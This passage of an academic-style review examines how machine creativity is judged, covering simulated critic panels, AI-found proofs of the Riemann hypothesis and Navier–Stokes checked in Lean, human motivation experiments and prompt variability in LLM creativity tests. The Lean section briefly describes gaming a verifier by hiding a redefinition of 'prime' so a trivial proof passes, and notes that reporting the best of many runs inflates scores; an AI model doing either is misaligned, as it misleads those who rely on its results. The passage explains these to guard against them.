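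- The program can judge a work without asking anyone at the time.
- It changes its standards without being told when or how.
- Neither its judgements nor its changes are purely random.

Jennings's imagined creator starts with no standards of its own. It shows its works to critics, learns to predict what each would think, and comes to like some critics more than others. At first, its own opinion is an average of their predicted opinions, weighted by how much it likes each critic. If it gives Ana three quarters of the weight and Ben one quarter, and predicts that Ana would rate a poem 0.9 and Ben 0.5, it rates the poem 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. It can now judge a poem without asking either of them, but its judgment is still based only on what it learned from them.

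Independent standards come from what Jennings calls pride. The creator remembers its greatest successes, and its design keeps their average rating from falling too far. If Ana's taste changes and she would now give the poem 0.3, the blend drops to 0.35. The creator must record Ana's new taste accurately, so it can protect the rating only by adding a standard of its own, perhaps that unrhymed poems are good. Once it has that standard, it can disagree with both critics.

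Jennings adds two routes. A creator that has to explain its opinions may give a tidy reason that was not the real one and then adopt it as a rule. It may also experiment to stay reasonably close to several critics it admires.

All this requires more than one critic. A single critic could give extreme ratings until the creator's standards changed in the direction the critic wanted. With many critics who also influence one another, no single critic could easily steer the creator. A language model trained to maximize the score from one reward model is in much the same position as a creator with a single critic, even if thousands of people supplied the ratings behind the reward model, because the training merges those ratings into one score.

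An attractive consequence of Jennings's account of a creative agent is that a program needs more contact with people to prove that its creativity is its own, whereas the usual approach would be to isolate it from them. But the argument relies heavily on unpredictability, and something can be impossible to steer without having standards, as the weather is. Jennings concedes that freedom from manipulation is not the same as acting purposefully, and that the creator only reacts to changes in other people's tastes. Jennings describes a design that nobody had yet built, and says that its main prediction, clusters of styles with no clear leader, "awaits empirical demonstration".

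### When the critics are language models

Language models make it possible to fill every role in the systems model with an agent that can read, write and give reasons. In one recent simulation, a virtual artist received feedback from a simulated field while another worked alone. The researchers measured each work's novelty by comparing it with other works, and its value by counting certain desired characteristics. The results suggested that virtual artists may do better inside the system than alone.

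That would be a useful finding about how to get better work from a language model, but less clearly a finding about recognition. If the simulated field favoured the same characteristics that the researchers counted, only one artist received feedback on what would score well. A stronger test would use judges with no connection to the simulated field to score both artists' works.

The same problem affects any field that a single model simulates. Ten agents with different names and biographies still share their training and probably many of their errors. Suppose that each agent's ratings correlate at 0.5 with a real field's verdicts, and that any two agents' ratings correlate at 0.9. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ten agents have a reliability of 0.99, which would be very good for a consensual assessment. But their average correlates with the real field at only 0.52, barely better than one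 agent alone. When judges are equally accurate individually, a panel is more accurate if its members agree less. If these agents correlated with one another at only 0.3, their reliability would fall to 0.81, but their average's correlation with the real field would rise to 0.82.

Agreement among the members of a simulated field is therefore evidence that they share a standard, but not that anyone else shares it. The risk of being misled is greatest when the same model also writes the works, because the simulated critics could then have the same habits as the writer, such as comparing time to a river, and fail to identify them as clichés.

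### Checking a simulated field against a real one

One simulation has reproduced real recognition rather well. Fraiberger and colleagues gave a program the first five exhibitions of each artist in their sample and had it choose where the artist would exhibit next, again and again. In their first version, the choice depended only on the current venue and on where earlier artists had gone from there. This version failed, because it sent everyone towards institutions of middling prestige. The second version also gave weight to the average prestige of the artist's past exhibitions:

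chance of a venue = constant × weight for past prestige × chance from the current venue

The program matched the real pattern, in which artists who started high stayed high. It worked best with a memory of about twelve exhibitions. It could predict how prestigious the institutions showing an artist would be, but not which institutions they would be. It learned its weights from the same art-world records it then reproduced, so it is better described as a summary of those careers than as a forecast of future ones.

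The program achieves this success without any information about the paintings. It would make the same prediction for a genius and a fraud if their first five exhibitions were at the same places. An accurate prediction of recognition may therefore reflect where artists exhibited rather than the creativity of their work, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use recognition as evidence of creativity.

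Saunders and Gero's agents have the opposite limitation. They respond to works, but the works are abstract patterns that no gallery or museum has ever accepted or rejected. Motz tested whether cliques and styles would emerge, but did not test whether the agents chose what people would choose. No society of picture-making or language-model agents appears to have predicted which works a real field would accept.

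Salganik and Watts suggest using their data to build simulations, because Music Lab recorded both what individuals did and what happened to each world. A simulation could start from the songs' appeal in the independent group and run the market a thousand times. It could give each song a range of likely results, but it should not try to predict the winner, which differed from world to world. Ranges meant to be right 80% of the time should contain about 80% of the 384 real results, one for each of 48 songs in eight worlds. Passing this test would show that the simulation included the right amount of chance.

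In the other test, a simulated field would read the poems submitted to a magazine and predict which ones the editors accepted. The poems would have to be newer than the models' training text, because the models might otherwise have memorized which ones succeeded. A second program would make the same predictions using only each author's record of earlier publications, like the gallery simulation. Reading the poems would have added something only if the simulated field predicted better than this program. In that case, the simulated field would at least be responding to something in the poems that editors also respond to, and a benchmark could reasonably use it to screen new poems for that magazine.

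## Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

A mathematical proof leaves much less room for taste than a poem, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not, and a computer can now check every step. In Lean, a widely used program for this, an author writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if fixed rules lead from a few axioms to the theorem. The kernel has no information about who wrote the proof, so a source label or a famous name cannot affect the result. Mathematics should therefore be the strongest case for judging work by its output, and the theorems that AI systems proved in late 2026 are a good test of this approach.

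### Two proofs and how people checked them

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

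On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

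Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered them the day after the release. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts had vetted.
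2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The third question guards against hidden changes to definitions. Suppose someone is trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and hides a line in one of the files that redefines "prime" as "odd". The theorem would then be trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement catches this. No program can fully answer the first question, though, because it is about what people mean. So even a verdict of "correct" rests on some human judgement, but the experts made that judgement without reference to Claude's proof.

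The invariant subspace problem had a much shorter solution. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

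### New, correct and worthless

The sum of two randomly chosen forty-digit numbers is almost certainly unpublished, and the proof checker Lean would accept a proof that it is correct. The result is new and correct, but nobody would call it creative.

The sum has no importance, and a proof checker cannot measure importance. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, says that mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of "depth, difficulty, and significance". Mathematicians had judged the Riemann hypothesis important by those standards long before anyone had the answer, and Claude's proof was important because the problem was.

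This helps the output view more than it hurts it, because mathematicians had fixed the standard more than a century before language models existed, so nobody could have chosen the problem to make a machine look good. The problem's fame is also good evidence that the proof was original. So many people had looked for a proof that a correct one was almost certainly new in history, whereas for a theorem nobody seemed to have considered, someone would have to search the literature to check.

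The strong form of the recognition view fits this case badly. The proof was already valid when it was released, a day before the Lean community certified it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that on 25 November the proof still awaited recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem. If recognition made the proof creative, whether it was creative on that date would depend on whether the Lean community or the Clay Institute counted as the field.

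A machine that proposed its own theorems would be harder to judge. Lean could verify that the theorems were true, but someone would still have to decide whether they were worth having, without a famous question as a guide. The proofs of 2026 are therefore much stronger evidence that machines can find answers than that they can find good questions.

A new proof can also be made of old ideas. On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the argument appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. Working out which steps are new takes people who know those areas. For an earlier result on the zeta function, Anthropic had used Lean tools to check that it was correct, while Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman,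 studied how it related to previous work.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. Rubinstein (2026) describes both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and reports that he found no errors when he checked the original and the compact edition. The theorem statements are identical in every version. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems.

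| Version | Length | Complete proof? | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million lines | Yes | Anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes | People who want to check it |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes | People who want to follow the argument in Lean |
| Rubinstein's guide (draft) | 265 pages | No | Number theorists who want to understand it |

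A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise gains almost nothing from the shorter versions, because the original already showed that it was true. The shorter versions are much more useful to someone who wants to check the proof on modest computers. The original has 175,187 files and the compact edition has 794, which six checkers finished checking in five hours.

A person trying to learn the argument will probably prefer the readable edition, even though it is about four times as long as the compact one. A program therefore could not score the improvement just by counting lines. The guide may be even more useful, although it does not yet prove the theorem. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright.

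De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain the difference using two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. Writing about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a certified answer is not yet a real solution. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product.

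They are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. But it is odd to say that nobody has solved a problem when everyone knows the answer and has a valid proof of it. Their objection is also partly temporary, because people may come to understand a proof that was unreadable when it appeared. And it does not apply equally to all machine proofs, since a five-page counterexample is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

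A readable proof also has to be valid. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and was trying to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Torres also describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Lean checks only the Lean proof, so it cannot confirm a written proof that uses a different argument.

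By the standard definition of creativity, the rewritten Riemann proof is less original than the first, because the reference set now includes a proof of the same theorem, but it has more value to most readers. A single score would hide this difference. Because the value depends on readers, evaluating it requires some social context, but readers' understanding is easier to test than their taste. People who understand a proof should be able to adapt it to a similar problem, or to say which step fails when someone removes an assumption.

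### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

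Twelve hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results that he and Alpöge had obtained with several AI models, including OpenAI's. One result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to this work and benefited from it.

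OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, and says that the proofs differ significantly. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to the result for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science and KDnuggets report a firmer statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

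Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to get the same result with a smooth force.

Lean's result would be the same whichever account is true. The parties do not dispute that the Navier–Stokes theorem was new in history. They disagree about where some of the ideas came from, and settling that requires a record of what information reached each team and each model, and when. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it is informative, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth a great deal of computing. OpenAI can reply that it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, so they did not need the rumour to direct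 them to a particular version.

If the two teams' proofs shared several unusual steps, that would be evidence of copying, but different proofs would not rule it out, since both could have started from the same hint. Better evidence would come from dated prompts, the agents' messages and a list of what went into the model's training. OpenAI holds most of those records, so an outside investigator would have to examine them.

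The dispute hardly affects the claim that this proof is creative. It matters much more to a claim that OpenAI's system equals research mathematicians, which depends on how much the system contributed. The proof is also weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, so the other problems can't be counted as successes or as fair failures.

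The value of the result is also less settled than its correctness. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the problem's importance did not come from its direct physical applications, since engineers and forecasters already know what their simulations can do. Tao worried that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. On that view, much of a proof's value lies in what other mathematicians learn from it and do next.

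### Google's account of new pictures

Mathematics has also entered the argument about machine creativity in a way unrelated to AI proving theorems. In July 2026, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, by the Google researcher Chen (2026), offered a mathematical explanation of how image generators produce pictures that are not in their training data. News coverage presented this as Google's proof that its AI is creative.

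A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, using a "score function" that gives the direction of each step. Chen's simplest example has only two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. A perfect score function would pull every point on the left to −1 and every point on the right to +1, so the model could only reproduce its examples. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother function, without the sudden switch in the middle. Points near the middle then move more slowly, and some come to rest between the two examples.

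Chen argues that, with images, the smoothing weakens the pull towards particular training pictures but hardly affects the pull towards realistic pictures in general, so the results can be both realistic and new. The underlying paper, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2025), deals mainly with very simple arrangements of training data, so its account of the mechanism is more secure than any conclusion about a particular commercial image generator.

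In Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, Tom May accepts the mathematics but objects to the word "creative". He argues that a model that settles between two training images has nothing to express. Monet painted Rouen Cathedral about thirty times to learn how changing light altered it, and May sees no such problem or purpose in the model.

Chen defines creativity as the ability to generate new data instead of memorising the training set. Under that definition, the explanation is a good answer to people who think image generators only copy. It does not show that the pictures have value beyond looking realistic, and a realistic picture halfway between two dull photographs may well be dull. May's point about purpose concerns whether the model is a creative agent, which Chen's mathematics does not cover. But May also traces Van Gogh's skies partly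 to Japanese prints, so drawing on existing pictures cannot disqualify the machine.

Lean checks finished proofs. Chen's theory describes how a model arrives at a picture but doesn't provide a way to tell a good picture from a bad one, so it doesn't give art the kind of test that Lean gives mathematics.

### Which other work a program can check

AI's success in mathematics may owe a lot to the same programs that check its results. Alper and colleagues point out that developers can generate huge numbers of problems, check the answers automatically and use the results to train their models. They add that developers often assume the skill will extend to reasoning in general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

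If they are right, models have had the best training in the domains where outputs are easiest to score. Averaging a model's results over those domains would then exaggerate how creative it is elsewhere. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about what a person and a model can do together in mathematics, but only weak evidence about the model's short stories.

| Work | What a program can check | What it leaves to people |
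|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step is valid | Importance, explanation and the source of the ideas |
| Chess move | Mostly, whether it improves the chance of winning | Whether it is beautiful or instructive |
| Chip or computing system | Speed, cost and energy use | Whether those are the right goals |
| Tang-style poem | Some rules of prosody, and copied lines | Nearly everything else |

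Engineering may suit the output view even better than mathematics. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to use the company's computers more efficiently, which saved 0.7% of its total computing resources. The saving is worth the same whether or not anybody understands or admires the method. Judging the method's originality would require comparing it with methods that engineers already knew.

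In mathematics, the output view is right about correctness. When mathematicians already wanted to solve a problem, it also supports the claim that a particular proof is original and effective. It is weaker when nobody asked for the theorem, or when people mainly want an explanation. A program can check much less in poetry, where a poem could pass every test and still bore all its readers.

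## How the working situation changes what people and machines produce

Time and help can determine whether a person or machine produces a proof at all, even though a computer can check the finished proof without information about either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents several days, whereas a volunteer in a creativity experiment may get 15 minutes, cardboard and glue. Every score for a person or a machine is for work done under particular conditions, and psychologists have deliberately varied those conditions for people since the 1970s.

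### Expecting a verdict

In an experiment published in 1979, Amabile asked university students to make paper collages. Amabile and Pillemer recount that students who expected art experts to evaluate their collages generally made less creative ones.

Amabile, with Phyllis Goldfarb and Shereen Brackfield, reported two more tests in *Social Influences on Creativity* (1984). In one, 48 women at Brandeis University each wrote a five-line poem about joy, supposedly for research on handwriting. The experimenter told half of them that experts would judge the poem's content and that they would receive the verdict by post. Ten poets rated the poems on a 40-point scale. The average was 16.7 for women who expected a verdict and 23.1 for the others. The published test statistic implies a very large gap, about 1.1 standard deviations. Writing alone or in a room with three others made no difference.

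In the other test, 40 women made collages. Expecting to be evaluated lowered the average creativity score from about 22.5 to 18.3, or by about 0.85 standard deviations. It did not affect the collages' technical quality, so carelessness alone does not explain the lower scores.

Amabile explains such results with a componential theory, in which creative work depends on skill in the domain, general habits of creative thinking, and intrinsic motivation (wanting to do the task for its own sake). These components multiply, so a highly skilled person with no motivation would produce nothing creative. The social setting can affect all three, but it affects motivation most directly. A capable person may therefore score low because of the setting.

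The evidence that motivation causes the drop is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. The women who expected their poems to be judged were less satisfied with them but reported no less interest in writing them. Those who expected their collages to be judged felt more anxious and somewhat more distracted, and distraction alone might have lowered their scores.

The 1979 experiment also had an exception. Students who expected evaluation but were given specific hints for making a creative collage produced work that the judges rated higher, even though they became less interested in the activity. Detailed instructions can evidently make up for a discouraging situation, at least when the judges reward what the instructions recommend.

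### Five minutes on reasons for writing

Amabile (1985), in *Motivation and Creativity*, tried to change people's motives directly, without a judge or a prize. Seventy-two creative writers, mostly students, were each paid three dollars for about an hour. They wrote a short poem about snow and then read a story. Some of them spent the last five minutes of the reading time ranking seven reasons for writing. One group ranked internal reasons, such as liking to play with words, and another ranked external ones, such as impressing teachers or knowing that a bestseller had made its author financially secure. Everyone then wrote a poem about laughter, and 12 poets rated all the poems.

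| Reasons the writers ranked | Writers | Average for "Snow" (before) | Average for "Laughter" (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 18.18 | 18.78 |
| Internal | 24 | 18.76 | 19.88 |
| External | 23 | 18.19 | 15.74 |

The writers who had ranked external reasons scored about 0.66 standard deviations below those who had ranked none. That is a large effect for a five-minute questionnaire, but the groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 standard deviations. Ranking internal reasons did not reliably raise scores. Amabile suggests that these writers already wrote for enjoyment, so ranking those reasons made little difference.

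The writers were keen but not professionals. Center for Positive Organizations' *How your work environment influences your creativity* reports that they wrote for at least 30 hours a week, but the original paper gives an average of 6.3 hours and a maximum of 18. The experiment is good evidence that a student's poem can get worse without any change in the student's skill, but weaker evidence about established poets, who have presumably had more practice at ignoring thoughts of money and fame.

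### When a reward helps

Early experiments on reward showed the same pattern. In *The Creative Trait Motivation Scales*, Taylor and Kaufman describe a 1986 study in which schoolchildren could play with an instant camera. Children who were told that the camera was a reward for doing some creative tasks did them less creatively than children who were told that it was just one of the tasks. Both groups expected to use the camera, so the difference must have come from what it meant to them. Amabile also found that children made less creative collages when they were competing for toys at a party. With Judith Gitomer, she found that restricting children's choices had a similar effect.

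Later work has made the findings on reward much less consistent. Taylor and Kaufman cite a 2009 study by Eisenberger and Aselage, which found that rewards for merely completing a task reduced creativity, while rewards for reaching a certain standard increased it. In a University of Illinois account of his research, Ravi Mehta objects that most of the earlier studies tested children and did not tell them the reward was for being creative. People offered a reward for creativity also learn what the experimenter wants, so the reward works partly as an instruction.

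Money does not always make a difference. In *Can cognitive discovery be incentivized with money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) found in five experiments that pay had no effect on how well people discovered a rule. In a sixth experiment, people had to recognise categories without having to learn them, and pay had a large effect. Money may make people try harder without helping them discover a pattern.

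The effect of expected evaluation on creativity can depend on its purpose. In a 2001 experiment by Shalley and Perry-Smith, people were more creative when they expected feedback they could learn from than when they expected someone only to check on them.

Amabile and Pillemer still think most of the evidence supports the importance of intrinsic motivation. FORRT's *Motivational mechanisms of employee creativity*, a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2026 replication of the link between employees' intrinsic motivation and their creativity. But that replication reanalysed existing data, so it cannot show whether motivation produced the creativity. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the same person can score differently depending on the purpose a reward or judge seems to serve.

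### More time and a clearer brief

Time limits and instructions matter more for comparisons with machines, because every test has them. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier experiments on both.

Across 12 studies, people with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher. One likely reason is that obvious ideas come first, so someone who has to stop early misses the unusual ones. Across 38 studies, explicitly telling people to be creative raised their originality by 0.83 but their overall scores by only 0.26, and had practically no effect on how many ideas they had.

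Both larger figures are probably too high. The pattern of results suggested that studies with small effects were missing, both for time and for the effect of instructions on originality. The effect of time was 0.55 in American studies and 2.40 in the few from elsewhere, and Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated none of the studies of time limits as strong. The American figure is a safer guide, and an effect of that size would still move an average person past about a fifth of the group.

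### A human partner or a chatbot

Collaborators are part of the working situation too. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an interview for Penn State, that Roger Beaty, Clin Lai and colleagues at the university randomly assigned people to work with another person or an AI chatbot. Partners in the 68 human pairs and 72 human-AI pairs took turns listing uses for everyday objects and writing stories.

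The human pairs listed about 10 uses per object, and the people working with AI listed about 12. The chatbot's ideas were also longer, at 13 words compared with three for people's ideas. If each partner supplied half the ideas, a list made with AI would have nearly 100 words and a human pair's list about 30. The lists made with AI looked more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

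Pairs of people produced more varied ideas than people working with a chatbot, and the gap grew as they worked. The ideas that participants wrote themselves were also more varied when their partner was human, so the gap cannot be due only to the chatbot repeating itself.

The study compared working with a chatbot to working with a human partner. It therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot made people's ideas less varied, or the human partner made them more varied, than if they had worked alone. Lai suggests, as one interpretation, that people may have been less engaged with the AI, which would fit Amabile's theory. The result also doesn't show what the chatbot could do alone.

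### The same model with a different prompt

The prompt is the machine's equivalent of a brief. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each combination 100 times. Some prompts added an example, a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas. Others changed only the wording or added spelling mistakes. A program rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5. The table breaks down the variation in the results.

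| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Running the same model and prompt again | 11% | 34% |

The square roots of these shares give the relative sizes of typical gaps in originality. The typical gap between two prompts was 94% as large as the gap between two models, and the gap between two runs of the same model on the same prompt was about half the gap between models. If runs follow a bell curve, someone who ran a model ten times and kept the most original list would raise its score by nearly 0.8 of the standard deviation between models. Reporting only that list could make an average model look like one of the better ones.

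These shares would change with a different selection of models and prompts. The models ranged from the small Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro. If only the strongest models were compared, the choice of model would probably matter less and the prompt relatively more. The scoring program also tended to favour longer ideas, though the ranking of the models held after adjusting for length.

Small differences in prompt wording also make studies hard to compare. Haase and colleagues used a basic prompt that asked for "all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle". The prompt in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asked for "distinct, feasible uses" for a rope, each described in five words or fewer. A model that follows the word "feasible" may leave out its strangest ideas. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark that takes 100 samples from each model at a fixed temperature, advises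 researchers to examine its choice of prompt before using its results.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) has a good design for separating the effect of a persona from that of better instructions. It adds each persona to the same basic prompt and limits each proposed use to five words with no adjectives, so a talkative persona gains nothing by writing more.

### Settings, reasoning and company

Sampling settings have less predictable effects. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) raised temperature and "top p" to their maximum values. Top p controls how many of the less likely words a model may choose from. The change improved two models' creativity scores and lowered two others'. As Wang and colleagues found, a higher temperature can increase novelty while ruining quality, so the best setting depends on the model and on how creativity is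 scored.

Some models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. The version of Qwen 3 that does this scored 0.12 points higher for originality in the plastic-bottle test than the version that doesn't, but listed 30 ideas on average instead of 48.

The effects of tools, memory and other agents on creativity scores are much less certain. Franceschelli and Musolesi explain that a search result, a stored note or another agent's message becomes part of the text the model receives before its next step. Since prompts matter so much, these additions could matter too, but the plastic-bottle experiment cannot show by how much, because every run started afresh. Feedback from a simulated field seemed to help a virtual artist, but this is only weak evidence of their effect.

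Few of these conditions are the same for a machine as for a person.

| Machine's condition | Nearest human condition | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be original | The same instruction | The brief can be identical, even if it works differently |
| Search engine | The same search engine | A real counterpart if both may use it |
| Reasoning before answering | More time | A resemblance, since the same minute allows very different amounts of work |
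| Repeated runs | Several drafts | A resemblance, since a person remembers earlier drafts |
| Stored memory | A notebook | Closer to a notebook than to experience, since the underlying model stays the same |
| Other agents | Collaborators | A resemblance, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas |
| Temperature | None | No counterpart |

Reward and expected evaluation have no established counterpart for machines. Promising a chatbot a prize may change its answer, but that would be an effect of the prompt, not evidence that the chatbot wanted the prize. Training rewards are no closer a counterpart, because they alter the model before it receives the task, whereas the promise of a camera changed how children approached a task they could already do.

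### Are the effects large enough to matter?

Conditions have varied widely in published comparisons of people and machines. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, list eight earlier tests of people against chatbots. On the tests' main measures, two favoured people, four favoured the machines, one was tied and one was split. Four of the eight used paid participants from the website Prolific, and three had fewer than 50 people. The chatbots also differed, so the conditions cannot explain all the disagreement.

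A human baseline depends on whether the volunteers were paid or hurried, and a model's score depends on how carefully its prompt was tuned, so neither measures a fixed level of ability. Researchers who claim that a system reliably produces creative work therefore have to specify the prompt and settings. If they claim that it equals people, they also have to specify the conditions the people worked under.

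For originality and rated creativity, the results mostly suggest that these effects are not small compared with the difference between people and machines. Tutone and colleagues' readers rated machine stories only 0.11 points above human ones on a five-point scale. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, that gap is a fifth of the 0.55 standard deviations that people gained from extra time in the American studies. Domanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o was less original than the more creative of their 81 students and more original than the less creative ones. They attribute its lead over the less creative students partly to the students' motivation and partly to the model's settings. With gaps like these, a longer time limit or a better prompt could change whether people or machines score higher.

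The working situation explains some other differences less well. Prompts accounted for only 4% of the variation in how many ideas models listed. Even with better prompts, models still compared time to a river far too often. A typical volunteer could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with an extra hour or a friendlier examiner.

Researchers can't correct an unfair comparison by adding a published effect, even a large one, to one side's score, because the size of the effect depends on the conditions. Telling people to be creative raised their originality by 1.84 standard deviations when they had unlimited time, but by only 0.49 when their time was limited. Models also respond differently to the same prompt, and particular pairings of model and prompt accounted for 12% of the variation in originality. A researcher who wants to know how people would do with more time and clearer instructions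 has to retest them under those conditions.

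## How to compare people and machines fairly

Before retesting anyone, researchers have to decide what they are testing for. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) sets out a three-step way to do this, known as SPECS.

1. State what creativity means, first in general and then in the system's domain.
2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

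Jordanous recommends a general definition of creativity with 14 components. To find them, Jordanous compared research papers on creativity with papers on other subjects, identified 694 words that were unusually common in the creativity papers, and grouped words with similar meanings. The components include originality, value, independence, dealing with uncertainty, and social interaction.

### What evaluators have to declare

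One of Jordanous's case studies compared four programs that improvise music. The table shows the choices that had to be made public.

| Choice | What Jordanous declared |
|---|---|
| Definition | The 14 components |
| Weights | Based on comments by 34 people, nearly all musicians: 14.9% for social interaction, 13.9% for intention and emotional involvement, 12.5% for competence in the domain, 5.8% for originality, 5.1% for value |
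| Judges | Six improvisers who also knew about programming, with three judging each program |
| Information | Half an hour with recordings, a paper on how the program works and any reviews or interviews |
| Scale | 0 to 10 for each component |

GenJam, a program that plays jazz with live musicians, came first with a weighted average of 5.0, and the others scored 3.3, 2.5 and 2.4. The highest possible score was about 7.1, because the weights add up to 100 and Jordanous averaged over 14 components. But on value alone, Impro-Visor scored 0.3 points higher than GenJam. With three judges per program, that gap may be chance, but it shows how the choice of definition could decide the winner. An evaluator who used only the standard definition would have left out components that make up 89% of these musicians' weighting.

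Researchers often don't assess whether their programs are creative. *Creativity vs quality* (Jordanous, 2018) reports a survey of 75 programs presented as creative. Researchers had assessed only 26 of them for creativity, and another 32 only for quality or accuracy. Some judges of the music programs said that they could not separate "creative" from "I like it", and several wanted a definition, which Amabile's technique deliberately withholds. A benchmark can first ask judges to rate overall creativity without a definition, and then to rate originality, value and liking separately.

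SPECS lets evaluators choose their own definition of creativity, so they should publish that definition, the weights and the planned analysis before any person or machine produces work for the comparison.

The procedure was designed for programs, but Jordanous suggests trying it on people too, as "creative systems". That would need further rules, because the judges in the case study knew that every entrant was a program. For example, a benchmark to test whether a language model writes short poems as creative as those of published poets would have to specify what the model and the poets are given, what they submit, and who judges the results.

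### The same brief, library and help

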